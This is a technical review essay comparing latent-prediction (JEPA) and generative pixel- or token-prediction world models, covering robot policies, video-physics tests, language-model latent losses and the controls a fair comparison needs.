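An experiment by Li, Kumar and Pathak also gives reason to doubt that the benefit extends to generative pretraining. On CivilComments, they moved the class token to the end of the text, so the model learned to predict the text without knowing its class, much as in ordinary pretraining, and to predict the class from the text.

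| What the model learns to predict | Familiar accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The class | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the class | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text, given the class | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The benefit came from using the generative model to make the decision, and learning to generate the text made no difference by itself. This was joint training on a small dataset, so pretraining on a broad one might still help, but for a different reason from the one the toy example illustrates.

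Model size doesn't explain the results either. The image generators had 395 million parameters and the smallest image classifiers 26 million, but larger classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. In the main text comparison, the generative classifier was the smaller model. The main practical drawback of generative classifiers is the computation they need, since they have to evaluate the input under every class. The researchers call this currently impractical, especially for diffusion models.

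### Robot policies that start from a video generator

A robot policy can use a generative model's predictions without a separate classifier or planner. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces *DreamZero*, a 14-billion-parameter world-action model that starts from the Wan video generator and learns to produce future frames and robot actions together. The idea is that the generator already contains a lot of information about how objects move, so the new training mainly has to connect that motion to the robot's controls.

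The researchers collected about 500 hours of demonstrations with a two-armed mobile robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They tested the policy in a different geographic location, with objects that were not in its training data. The baselines were vision-language-action models, which start from models trained on images and text and don't predict future frames. The scores below are average task progress, which gives partial credit for completing some of the steps. The last column gives the score of the best baseline that had also been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots.

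| Test in unfamiliar places | DreamZero | Baselines without earlier robot training | Best baseline with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks from training | 62.2% | Near 0% | 27.4% |
| 10 new tasks | 39.5% | Under 1% | 16.3% |

The new tasks included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces, which are much larger changes than a new colour or texture. DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best baseline on both sets. On 20 new tasks with a different robot arm, it made 49% progress but fully succeeded in only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). The two baselines succeeded in 5 and 3 attempts.

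Ye and colleagues also varied the data and the size of the model. The model made 50% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks after training on 500 hours of varied demonstrations, compared with 33% after 500 hours of repeated demonstrations of 70 tasks. Reducing the model from 14 billion to 5 billion parameters lowered progress from 50% to 21%. The baselines stayed at 0% at both sizes, so a bigger model wasn't enough without video pretraining.

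Video without action labels may help too. After more training on 12 minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks, DreamZero's progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are 8 and 10 points, so the gain is uncertain.

DreamZero partly supports the argument about inspection. Most of its failures began with an error in the generated video, which the robot then followed accurately, so a developer can watch the video and see what went wrong. It also weakens the objection that generation is too slow. Ye and colleagues reduced the time for each batch of actions from 5.7 to 0.15 seconds, although they needed two very powerful chips. They contrast DreamZero with JEPA world models that have to search for actions, but V-JEPA Policy shows that latent prediction doesn't require a search either.

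The evidence favors video pretraining over pretraining on still images and text, but it doesn't show whether a latent predictor trained on the same internet video would have done worse. We also can't calculate a relative drop in performance, because there are no scores from familiar places.

### Does the policy need to generate the future?

A more controlled study, by Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, separates the effect of learning from video from the effect of predicting it while the robot acts. Two versions of a policy used the same video generator, training data and training budget. In one, the network that chose the actions could read the video network's representation of the future. In the other, it could read only the representation of the present. (They call the second version a "latent" model, but both learn to generate video and neither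 uses a JEPA loss.)

On the standard LIBERO tasks, the two versions scored 97.8% and 96.9%. Their scores differed more under less familiar conditions. The last column shows Simple-WAM, a third version the researchers developed from these results.

| Test | With the future | Without it | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
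| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, with video but no action labels | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |

The two versions scored nearly the same on familiar tasks, so the 14-point gap on LIBERO-Plus can't come from one being better in general. This is good evidence that a policy built on a video generator is more robust when it predicts the future at test time.

This also helps explain why FastWAM, the version without the future, lost almost half its success on LIBERO-Plus in the comparison with V-JEPA Policy. Much of that loss came from how the policy used its video generator. Simple-WAM starts from the same generator and scores about the same as the basic V-JEPA Policy, though Simple-WAM is more than six times larger.

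The policy does surprisingly well without a finished picture of the future. When Zhou and colleagues ran only the first of the generator's ten denoising steps on one group of LIBERO tasks, the policy kept almost all of its advantage. Running the other nine steps raised success by at most 1.8 points on any of the four tests, and slightly lowered it on LIBERO-Plus.

Simple-WAM runs the video network once, with pure noise in place of the future frames, and passes that network's internal values to the action network. It takes 75 milliseconds per batch of actions, compared with 287 for the full generator. It may also be more robust because it doesn't generate future frames, which an unusual camera image can corrupt. Replacing the noise with zeros lowered success under perturbation by 22 points, probably because the generator had never trained on such an input.

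This is partly consistent with LeCun's view, since the robot doesn't need the pixels to act. But the useful internal values came from a network trained to generate video, so learning to predict detail didn't prevent it from learning something more general.

Results were weaker on new tasks, where every policy scored very low without any data from those tasks. Simple-WAM's 73.6% came after its video network had trained on recordings of the tasks, so only the actions were new. DreamZero did better on new tasks without such recordings, but it trained on far more varied demonstrations and its main score gives partial credit.

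A policy can also do well on LIBERO-Plus without predicting the future. π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model with extensive robot pretraining, scored 84.4%, higher than Simple-WAM. Varied robot data can apparently provide much of the same robustness as future prediction.

### Physical laws outside the training range

A policy can manage with a rough prediction of the next second or two, but a video generator that had learned a physical law should also predict motion at speeds missing from its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using a two-dimensional simulator in which balls move at constant speed, collide or fall. They trained diffusion models on 30,000 to 3 million videos and gave them the first three frames of each test video, enough to work out the speed.

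For constant motion within the training range, a 310-million-parameter model had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring the real videos. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data and larger models reduced the error inside the range but made no consistent difference outside it.

The models seemed to copy similar training examples. After training only on fast balls, a model tended to speed up slow ones. When the researchers added mirrored videos to the training data, slow balls sometimes reversed direction, although no ball did so in the training videos. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned a blue ball into a square and a red square into a ball in all 1,400 tests. It had matched examples by colour rather than shape. This counts against the case for pixels, because the model kept a superficial detail at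 the expense of a more important one.

Kang and colleagues found much better results when familiar objects appeared in new combinations. They placed four of eight kinds of object in each scene and asked people to identify generated videos that violated physics. When the number of combinations in training increased from 6 to 60, the share of videos judged to violate physics fell from 67% to 10% on unseen combinations. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, though the larger training set also contained ten times as many videos.

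Kang and colleagues didn't test a latent predictor, so the failure at new speeds doesn't show that one would do better. A latent predictor trained only on fast balls would have no training signal for slow ones either. They also trained the diffusion models from scratch on simple simulations, so their results provide little evidence about what a generator gains from training on broad video.

### What newer video models have changed

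Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, fine-tuned six pretrained generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's. They were trained with the standard generative loss, with no term for physical laws.

Before fine-tuning, none of the six models produced a normal swing. Afterwards, the best model, Wan, predicted the lamp's horizontal position with an average error of 18.7 mm, less than one pixel, on 400 new cases. These included new earthquakes and buildings, objects other than lamps, and lengths somewhat outside the training range. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through a video, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases, which would be difficult to do by replaying training videos.

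The most demanding test used a property of real pendulums. The time T for one swing grows with the starting angle θ, approximately as

T = T₀ (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the time for a very small swing and θ is in radians. A swing from 60 degrees should take about 7% longer than one from 10 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, so a model could almost ignore it without a noticeable increase in error. Five of the six models reproduced it when they received two seconds of earlier motion.

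Given a single frame, only Wan succeeded, in three of four random seeds. Hunyuan left the object hanging motionless at 60 degrees, although it reproduced the correct motion when given the two-second history. A model can therefore have learned a law but fail to apply it because it hasn't inferred the current state. Hunyuan's motion was less accurate than Wan's, yet it scored better on a standard measure of visual similarity. That weakens animajumdar's argument that video models are easy to improve because they have clear metrics.

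Kang and colleagues' conclusion no longer seems to hold for all video generators. Pretrained models can learn a quantitative law well enough to apply it to new objects and forces. But these six models had thousands of relevant training videos, and most of the new conditions were closer to the training data than Kang and colleagues' new speeds were. Without a version trained from scratch, we also can't tell how much the broad pretraining contributed.

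Scenes that combine several physical laws remain harder for video models. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, finds that these models generally do worse when the outcome of one event sets up the next, as when a falling object lands and hits another. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. *Apple-π* attributes this gap mainly to difficulty in identifying and tracking objects under realistic visual conditions.

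## Does the argument hold for models trained on text?

A photograph of a street includes leaves, shadows and camera noise, whereas a sentence about the street contains only what its writer chose to mention. Writers have therefore already done much of the filtering that LeCun wants an encoder to learn. A language model also avoids averaging several futures, because it gives every possible next token its own probability.

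Text still has nuisance variation. "The meeting is at noon" and "We meet at 12" mean nearly the same thing, but the next-token loss treats them as different targets. *BERT-JEPA* (2026) notes that language models remain sensitive to small changes in wording that preserve meaning. If an author chose between two phrasings by tossing a coin, the choice would add 0.69 to the loss whatever the model did, like the flicker in the linear example. But wording is usually partly predictable. An author who has written "noon" once will probably write it again, so a model can reduce its loss by representing the author's style.

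*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) develops this point by arguing that next-token prediction is itself a kind of JEPA. Let h(c) be the latent state for the text so far, c, and let w_v be the model's output vector for token v. If the correct next token is y, the loss is

−log p(y | c) = −h(c)·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h(c)·w_v)

The −h(c)·w_y term pulls the latent state towards the correct token's vector. The sum over the vocabulary pushes it away from the other tokens' vectors, which prevents collapse. The model thus learns to match the beginning of a document with its continuation. Both have the same author and style, so the paper predicts, but does not prove, that the model will use part of its latent state for style, much as the JEPAs in the slow-features experiments encoded a static background. If the prediction is right, the choice of pairs a model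 learns to match matters for text, as well as whether the loss is on tokens or latent states.

### When several completions are correct

Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The test result was ___", and "positive" and "negative" are equally likely. A token model can give each a probability of one half. A latent predictor trained on squared error has to output one point. If the encoder places the two completions at +1 and −1, the best prediction is 0, which corresponds to neither, and the average squared error is 1. The encoder could reduce this error to zero by giving both completions the same latent state, but that state would no longer distinguish a positive result from a negative one.

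Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, generalise this example. If a context has m plausible completions, each with probability at least α and each at least a distance Δ from the others in latent space, the squared error can't fall below

α² m(m − 1) Δ² / 2

With two completions, α = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this gives the error of 1 in the example. Dinh and Vo argue that the content of a hidden image patch usually varies less because the surrounding patches constrain it.

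Researchers tested the argument by training T-JEPA, a text version of I-JEPA, to predict the latent states of hidden words. They compared it with BERT, which predicts the hidden words themselves, and with other methods that use latent losses. They trained all the encoders on three million sentences, froze them, and tested them on IMDB and SNLI. The IMDB task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

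| Encoder | IMDB accuracy | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| Barlow Twins | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| VICReg | 63.1% | 43.9% |
| BYOL | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| T-JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% |

T-JEPA did no better than guessing, but this result exaggerates the problem with latent prediction for text, because T-JEPA relies on an EMA target encoder to prevent collapse and has no variance penalty. VICReg, which has a variance penalty, and Barlow Twins, which has a similar safeguard, both did better than guessing. Dinh and Vo predict that adding SIGReg to T-JEPA would keep its latent states varied but still leave it well behind BERT, though they haven't tested this.

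One comparison does support their explanation. BYOL did about as badly as T-JEPA when it had to match two versions of a sentence with different words hidden. When the researchers replaced some words in one version instead of hiding them, BYOL's IMDB accuracy rose to 61.8%. Replacement leaves both versions as complete sentences, so there is less to guess.

Dinh and Vo also argue that ambiguity causes the collapse, because in their main run the latent states were hard to predict before they collapsed. Their five repeat runs fit this order less well, since T-JEPA's latent states pointed in nearly the same direction for almost all of training. The encoder in those runs may have been close to collapse from the beginning.

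### Adding a latent loss to a language model

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, avoid this problem by keeping the next-token loss. They use data that comes in pairs, such as an English description of a search pattern and the code for that pattern. The loss is

next-token loss + λ × d(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))

where Enc is the language model's final latent state for a passage, Pred is a prediction that the same model makes after reading some extra marker tokens, and d is a distance based on the angle between the two vectors. The weight λ sets the importance of the latent loss. At test time, the model generates text in the usual way.

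Adding the latent loss raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 57.3% to 71.5% on a task that involves turning English descriptions into search patterns. The next-token loss was about the same with and without the latent loss, and training on tokens alone didn't reduce the latent error. So the model learned something from the latent loss that it hadn't learned from the token loss. Gains were much smaller on tasks where the paired texts were less closely matched. For example, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 21.6% on open-ended questions and from 69.4% to 70.5% on choosing how a passage continues.

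LLM-JEPA is trained with both token prediction and latent prediction, so comparing it with token prediction alone can't show that latent prediction is the better of the two. It also takes about twice as much computation per pass through the data, though Huang and colleagues reduced this by applying the latent loss to only some batches. They tuned the baseline's learning rate over four values, then kept the chosen rate for LLM-JEPA and tried up to 20 combinations of its two additional settings. Some of the gain could come from this extra tuning.

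Dinh and Vo report that when Huang and colleagues removed the token loss and kept only the latent loss, accuracy fell to 0%, which isn't surprising because nothing in the latent loss trains the model to write a search pattern. The result shows that a text generator needs some loss on its output, but not that its latent states are useless. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) point out a subtler problem in *ER-JEPA*: bringing the latent states of paired texts closer together doesn't necessarily make predictions accurate or stable. Their version also trains on stored examples from earlier batches, and they report that it consistently outperforms LLM-JEPA.

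Huang and colleagues describe LLM-JEPA as robust to overfitting because its accuracy holds up over more passes through the training data, which is different from robustness to distribution shift. In their closest test of shift, they first trained a model on groups of paraphrases, using each paraphrase to predict the latent state of the next. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on film and business reviews, using only the token loss. The earlier latent training significantly improved accuracy on the reviews. This is encouraging because paraphrases are the text equivalent of a scene under different lighting, but fine-tuning had already made the model familiar with the reviews before it was tested.

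### Replacing the token loss

Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2026), in *VL-JEPA*, go further and remove the token loss from the main training. Their model receives an image or video, often with a question, and predicts the latent state of the answer. A separate decoder turns this into words when someone needs to read it. If ŝ is the predicted latent state, s the correct answer's, and s_j those of all the answers in the batch, the loss is

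−log [exp(ŝ·s/τ) / Σ_j exp(ŝ·s_j/τ)]

where τ is a constant. (Training also applies the same loss in reverse, from answers to predictions.) This has the same form as the next-token loss, with whole answers in place of tokens.

Chen and colleagues give the example of asking what will happen if someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both correct but share no words. An encoder can place them close together, which gives the model a single target. In the test-result example, by contrast, the possible answers mean different things. Latent prediction should therefore work best when only the wording is uncertain.

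The paper compares two losses by training one model to predict latent states and another to predict tokens. Both models used the same frozen vision encoder, training data, batch size and number of training steps. The researchers tested them on video benchmarks that neither model had been trained on. Caption scores measure overlap with human-written captions, and classification scores measure how often the right label is among the model's top five.

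| Training examples | Latent prediction: captions | Token prediction: captions | Latent prediction: classification | Token prediction: classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| 15 million | 14.8 | 7.1 | 41.0% | 27.2% |

The latent model learned much faster, with about half as many trainable parameters. But its targets came from an existing text encoder, so its training signal included what that encoder had already learned about which sentences mean the same thing. The token model started from a pretrained language model, but its targets were only the words of the captions. The comparison was also short, and the token model might have caught up over a longer run. The full VL-JEPA trained on 3.3 billion examples, about 220 times as many as the comparison used.

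Without matching scores on familiar data, we can't tell whether the latent model is more robust or simply better.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether VL-JEPA's text encoder distinguishes a change in wording from a change in meaning. Each test has three captions, two of which mean the same thing. For example, "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat is being chased by a dog" have the same meaning, while "a cat chases a dog" has a different one. The encoder passes if the two captions with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the third. Random guessing would pass a third of the time.

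On captions where two objects swap places, CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, passed 13.5% of the tests. That is far below chance, so shared words probably misled it. VL-JEPA passed 42.0%, and the best other model passed 30.6%. Across all the types of change in this benchmark, VL-JEPA averaged 63.9% before fine-tuning and 58.4% afterwards, slightly below the best competitor's 58.6%. However, the competitors all learn by matching the latent states of images and captions, so this test doesn't compare latent prediction with token prediction.

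The VL-JEPA researchers say that token-based models currently excel at reasoning, using tools and acting as an agent, and that these tasks need broader evaluation. They don't present VL-JEPA as a general replacement for token-based models.

### Predicting a language model's next latent state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, bring language models closer to the world models used for robots. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can look back at every earlier token, so it has little need to summarise what has happened. Their method, NextLat, trains a small additional network to predict the transformer's next latent state from its current one and the next token, which plays the part of an action. The loss is

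next-token loss + λ₁ × error in the next latent state + λ₂ × KL

where the KL term measures how far the predicted latent state would lead to different token probabilities from the actual one.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts both the next token and the next latent state perfectly, each latent state must contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. They call such a latent state a belief state. The proof needs the token loss because, without it, a collapsed model could predict its own next latent state perfectly.

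One experiment used simulated taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The researchers gave each model new pairs of start and end points and checked whether it produced legal routes between them. In a harder version, they replaced 75% of the model's turns with random legal ones. They also trained a model to predict several future tokens instead of only the next one.

| Training | Legal routes | With detours | Relative drop |
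|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 12% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 95.0% | 3% |
| Next token and next latent state | 98.7% | 95.0% | 4% |

Adding the latent loss made the model much better at handling detours, but so did predicting more tokens. The benefit may come from predicting further ahead, whether in latent space or in tokens. In addition, the training routes were random walks, so random turns may not have differed much from the training data.

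The results were similar in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Some targets never appeared in training. Ordinary next-token training solved 33.1% of the test problems. NextLat solved 54.8% and multi-token prediction 39.2% when they predicted one step further ahead, but with eight steps they were close, at 58.7% and 57.3%. The latent loss got most of its benefit from a much shorter prediction, which may make it more efficient, but the token loss did almost as well with eight steps.

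Latent prediction's most striking result came from a test on longer inputs. The models had to track a series of rearrangements of five objects. The researchers trained them on sequences of 12 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 36. The transformer failed on the longer sequences even with NextLat, but the small network trained to predict the transformer's latent states was over 95% accurate at 36 tokens when it ran on its own after the first token.

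This is generalisation well beyond the training range, but much of it may come from the architecture. The small network applies the same update at each step, so it can process a sequence of any length. The transformer has only two layers, and it failed even when the researchers trained it directly on 36 tokens. A similar step-by-step network trained only on tokens would show how much the latent loss contributed.

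The gains were much smaller in ordinary language modelling. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2% but made next-token predictions slightly worse.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Teoh and colleagues took their taxi data from an earlier study by Vafa and colleagues. That study found that transformers almost always chose legal next turns, yet the street maps implied by their answers contained impossible roads. A model can therefore predict accurately on familiar data without having learned the system behind the data.

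In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in physics. They studied a model that accurately predicted planetary orbits. To test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they repeatedly fitted it to small artificial datasets that obeyed Newton's laws and examined how it extrapolated from each one. Its extrapolations showed little tendency to agree with those laws, and the law of gravity implied by its answers changed from one slice of the data to another.

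A model can predict a planet's orbit without having learned the law of gravity, because planets follow ellipses, which Kepler described before Newton explained them. Once the model has identified the ellipse and the planet's speed along it, it can continue the path. But to predict how the path would change if, say, another planet came close, it would need a law like Newton's.

A latent loss may not solve this problem. The shape of the ellipse stays the same throughout an orbit, so it is easy to predict, like a static background. A latent state that contains the ellipse and the planet's position on it is also enough to predict the rest of the orbit. It would therefore count as a belief state under Teoh and colleagues' theorem, even if the model never represented a force.

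*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks instead at inductive biases, the kinds of solution that a model tends to learn, and asks which ones lead a transformer to the underlying law. Restricting how much of the past a model can use is one plausible candidate. Suppose it receives only a planet's last two positions, x_t and x_{t−1}, with a short time Δt between them. A good estimate of the next position is

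x_{t+1} ≈ 2x_t − x_{t−1} + a(x_t) Δt²

where a(x_t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The rest of the formula just continues the current motion in a straight line. To predict the curve accurately, the model has to learn how gravity depends on position, whereas a model that receives the whole history can fit an ellipse. Developers could impose this restriction with either kind of loss.

A model trained with a loss on the data can still learn a physical law. The video generators, for example, reproduced a pendulum's slower swing at large angles. The orbit result is good evidence that accurate next-token prediction does not establish understanding, but weaker evidence that training on tokens prevents it.

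### Games that the model hasn't seen

Some critics make the stronger claim that systems trained on tokens can't cope with anything truly new. ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of this claim because it puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment in the benchmark at its release, while the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI.

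These systems are built on language models, so the scores are strong evidence against the claim that training on tokens prevents a model from handling novelty. They also show that it was risky to infer a permanent limit from the March result. The best models in March and September were built in broadly the same way, by pretraining on tokens and then training further, so the token loss alone can't explain either the low score or the high one.

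For the same reason, the scores are weak evidence about whether latent prediction would do better. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and may train on games that resemble the test. Changing the harness alone changed Astra's score by 37 points. None of these scores comes from a latent-prediction model with similar data and computing power, and there is no score on familiar games to use as a baseline for calculating a relative drop.

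## What would a fair comparison have to control for?

The software around a model can change its score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, the choice of planner can change which world model for robots performs best.

### The planner and its goal

Terver and colleagues trained many world models with latent losses, varying the encoder, predictor, training procedure and planner, and combined the best settings into a new model. They then compared it with DINO-WM using several planners. One planner was a sampling search like LeWorldModel's. Another started from random actions and repeatedly adjusted them in the direction that most reduced the predicted distance to the goal. The table shows success rates in percent on two tasks with a simulated robot arm and one in which an agent must pass through a door.

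| Task | DINO-WM, sampling | New model, sampling | DINO-WM, gradient | New model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 44.8 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| Reach past a wall | 35.1 | 41.6 | 49.9 | 39.7 |
| Go through a door | 64.1 | 78.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The new model scores higher on both arm tasks with the sampling search, and DINO-WM scores higher on both with the gradient search. These scores vary by 8 to 10 points from one training epoch to the next, so neither ranking is reliable. But a researcher who tried only one search method would have reported that one model was better. On the door task, the gradient search fails with both models because it gets stuck against the wall or at the edge of the image.

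The result also depends on how the search measures distance to the goal. On the door task, the new model led DINO-WM by 15 points when the sampling search used straight-line distance between latent states. When the search summed the absolute differences instead, the new model fell to 46.7% and DINO-WM to 48.7%.

Terver and colleagues chose their search settings by a careful grid search on DINO-WM, and they report that success is very sensitive to these settings. A pixel-trained model tested with the same settings would be using a planner tuned for a different latent space. A fair test would give every model the same budget for tuning its planner and report results for at least two planners. It could also compare the models without a planner, by running a fixed set of action sequences in the simulator and checking whether each model ranks highest the sequences that end nearest the goal.

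All the models should also plan towards the same kind of goal. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, the planning cost changed along with the loss. When the test changes a scene's colours, the goal image should have the new colours too. Otherwise it differs from the image of the current scene in a way that no action can remove.

### What the encoder has already learned

A fair comparison would have to control for pretraining data, which can make one encoder outperform another even when both learn in much the same way. In tests by Terver and colleagues, DINOv3 beat DINOv2 only in realistic-looking environments. In two simple mazes, a predictor took longer to train on DINOv3's features, and the final success rate was lower. They suggest that DINOv3's pretraining images were better suited to realistic scenes. If one of these encoders had been trained to predict pixels, the same results could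 have been mistaken for an effect of the training loss.

The way researchers use an encoder can matter as much as its training. V-JEPA is a video encoder, but Terver and colleagues got by far their best results from it by duplicating each frame and encoding each pair as a separate two-frame video. The more obvious method, encoding the whole sequence together, would have made V-JEPA look much worse.

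Freezing the encoder avoids some of these problems but changes what the experiment can test. If both models use the same frozen encoder, neither loss can affect which details the encoder keeps. The experiment can compare ways of training a predictor, as Terver and colleagues set out to do, but it can't test LeCun's claim that a latent loss lets the encoder drop irrelevant detail.

The amount and variety of training data must also match. When Terver and colleagues varied the share of their recordings used for training from 2% to 100%, every method they tested performed better with more data. Settings that seem unrelated to data can also change how much of it is usable. Giving the predictor a history of 14 frames instead of 3 reduced the usable share of their DROID videos from 99% to 86%, because some videos were too short.

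A fair comparison should also control for proprioception, a robot's readings of its own position and joints, which consistently improved success in the same study. Proprioception would also make a model look more robust to new colours, because joint readings don't depend on the colour of the wall. A test of visual robustness should therefore leave it out or give it to every model.

### Size, latent dimension and training steps

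A pixel model needs a decoder, so it has more parameters and uses more computation per training step than a latent model with the same encoder and predictor. If both models train for the same number of steps, the pixel model uses more computation, and if they train for the same time, it gets fewer updates. Researchers should report both comparisons, since either could favor one model.

A larger latent state can hold more information but may be harder to plan with. Terver and colleagues found that relative differences in distance to the goal were about ten times smaller with a large encoder than with a small one. Larger models helped on real robot data but not in their simulations. So an objective that works best with a small latent state might outperform the alternative in a simple maze but do worse on a real robot.

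JEPA-Bisim uses a bisimulation loss and latent states up to ten times smaller than DINO-WM's, so some of its robustness could come from the compression rather than the loss. Toso and colleagues tested JEPA-Bisim with three different pretrained encoders, which makes it less likely that the benefit depends on a peculiarity of DINOv2. A version of DINO-WM with equally small latent states and no bisimulation loss would help separate the effect of compression from that of the loss.

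The number of steps that a model predicts during training is easier to overlook, but it affects how quickly errors build up during planning. Terver and colleagues prove that, for a predictor that uses only the latest latent state, the error after H steps is at most

δ(Λ^H − 1)/(Λ − 1)

where δ is the largest error on a single step from a true latent state, and Λ limits how much the predictor can magnify a difference between two latent states. (Λ must not equal 1 in this formula.) Suppose one model has δ = 0.010 and Λ = 1.5, while another has δ = 0.015 and Λ = 1.2. The first predicts a single step more accurately, but after six steps its error limit is 0.21, compared with 0.15 for the second.

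Training a model on its own predictions can reduce this magnification, but it makes single-step predictions somewhat less accurate. The best number of steps was two in most simulated tasks and six on real robot data. If a latent model trains on six steps and a pixel model on one, a difference in planning success could come entirely from the number of steps.

### Collapse prevention, actions and augmentations

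Researchers should test a pixel model both with and without the SIGReg penalty used in the latent-prediction model. A pixel model doesn't need the penalty to prevent collapse, but the penalty also affects the distances that the planner uses. Without it, a pixel-trained latent state might stretch along the directions that encode bright scenery, and distance to the goal would then mostly measure scenery.

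Action labels can confound comparisons even among latent models. In the implementation by Maes and colleagues, PLDM's loss includes a term for identifying the action between two latent states, and LeWorldModel's does not. A difference in their results might therefore come from learning from actions rather than from how each model prevents collapse. The same problem applies to comparisons with pixel models. A fair comparison should train either all the models or none of them to identify actions, and give every predictor the actions in the same form.

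The comparison should also control for augmentations. If they vary colour during training, a new colour at test time is not entirely unfamiliar to the model. They can also reduce performance, as happened when Terver and colleagues applied V-JEPA 2's random cropping to robot videos, because the crop sometimes cut off part of the agent. The main experiment should use no augmentations, and a second could apply the same ones to every model.

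### Tuning, errors and probes

Trying more settings raises a model's reported score even if none of them is better than the rest. Suppose every setting has a true success rate of 50%, and researchers test each one on 50 episodes. The best of 4 settings will score about 57% on average, and the best of 20 about 63%. A method tested with 20 settings would appear to beat a baseline tested with 4 by about 6 points through luck alone. To avoid this, researchers should try the same number of settings for each model and then measure the chosen ones on new episodes.

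A programming error can have a larger effect. Terver and colleagues found that the code behind V-JEPA 2-AC miscalculated its two-step loss, so the model learned to repeat a prediction it had just received instead of predicting the following latent state. They corrected the error and retrained the model before comparing it with their own. The public version scored much worse than the retrained one on their planning test, but images decoded from its predictions looked about as good, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem.

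One safeguard is to test each baseline, including any generative one, on a task where it should do well. TD-MPC2 succeeded only 12% of the time on Push-T when Maes and colleagues trained it on fixed recordings. They then trained the same implementation on its usual tasks, where it collects new data as it learns, and it roughly matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning agent. This suggests that the low score came from learning on fixed recordings rather than from a mistake in the code.

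Comparisons that use probes can also mislead, because the ranking of encoders may depend on the layer and the kind of probe. Researchers should choose each encoder's layer on separate validation data, then report results from a linear probe, a small nonlinear probe and full fine-tuning. They should train the probes only on scenes without the shift, or the probes themselves will learn about it.

### One network, four losses

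To isolate the loss, researchers could train the same encoder f and predictor g on the same recordings, with a decoder d where needed, and use the loss

w₁‖g(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖² + w₂‖d(g(f(x), a)) − x′‖² + κR

Here x and x′ are successive images, a is the action between them, and R is a penalty against collapse with weight κ. Changing the other two weights gives four versions:

| Version | Latent weight w₁ | Pixel weight w₂ | Does the pixel loss train the encoder and predictor? |
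|---|---|---|---|
| Latent only | 1 | 0 | No |
| Latent with a separate decoder | 1 | 1 | No |
| Pixel only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the version with a separate decoder, a stopped gradient prevents the pixel loss from changing anything except the decoder, so this version should plan about as well as the latent-only one. If it doesn't, adding the decoder has affected training in some other way. For example, many training programs limit the total size of the gradient, so large decoder gradients could shrink the encoder's updates even though the two losses are otherwise separate. The limit should therefore apply to each part separately.

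Comparing this version with the one that uses both losses shows the effect of letting the pixel loss train the encoder and predictor. DINO-WM made a similar comparison in its ablation, but with a frozen encoder. The best balance between the two losses is unknown, so researchers should also try several values of w₂.

The pixel-only version needs special care during planning. Suppose the predictor always outputs −f(x′) instead of f(x′), and the decoder learns to account for the reversed sign. The pixel loss could still be zero, but every distance between a predicted latent state and the goal's latent state would be wrong, so the model would fail at planning even though its latent states contained all the information it needed.

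Also training the decoder to reconstruct the current image from f(x) would discourage this, but it would reward the encoder for storing flicker, which next-frame prediction does not. A better solution is to freeze all four encoders after training and train a new predictor on each one's latent states, using the same latent loss and number of prediction steps. Any systematic difference in planning success would then come from what the encoders learned from their original losses.

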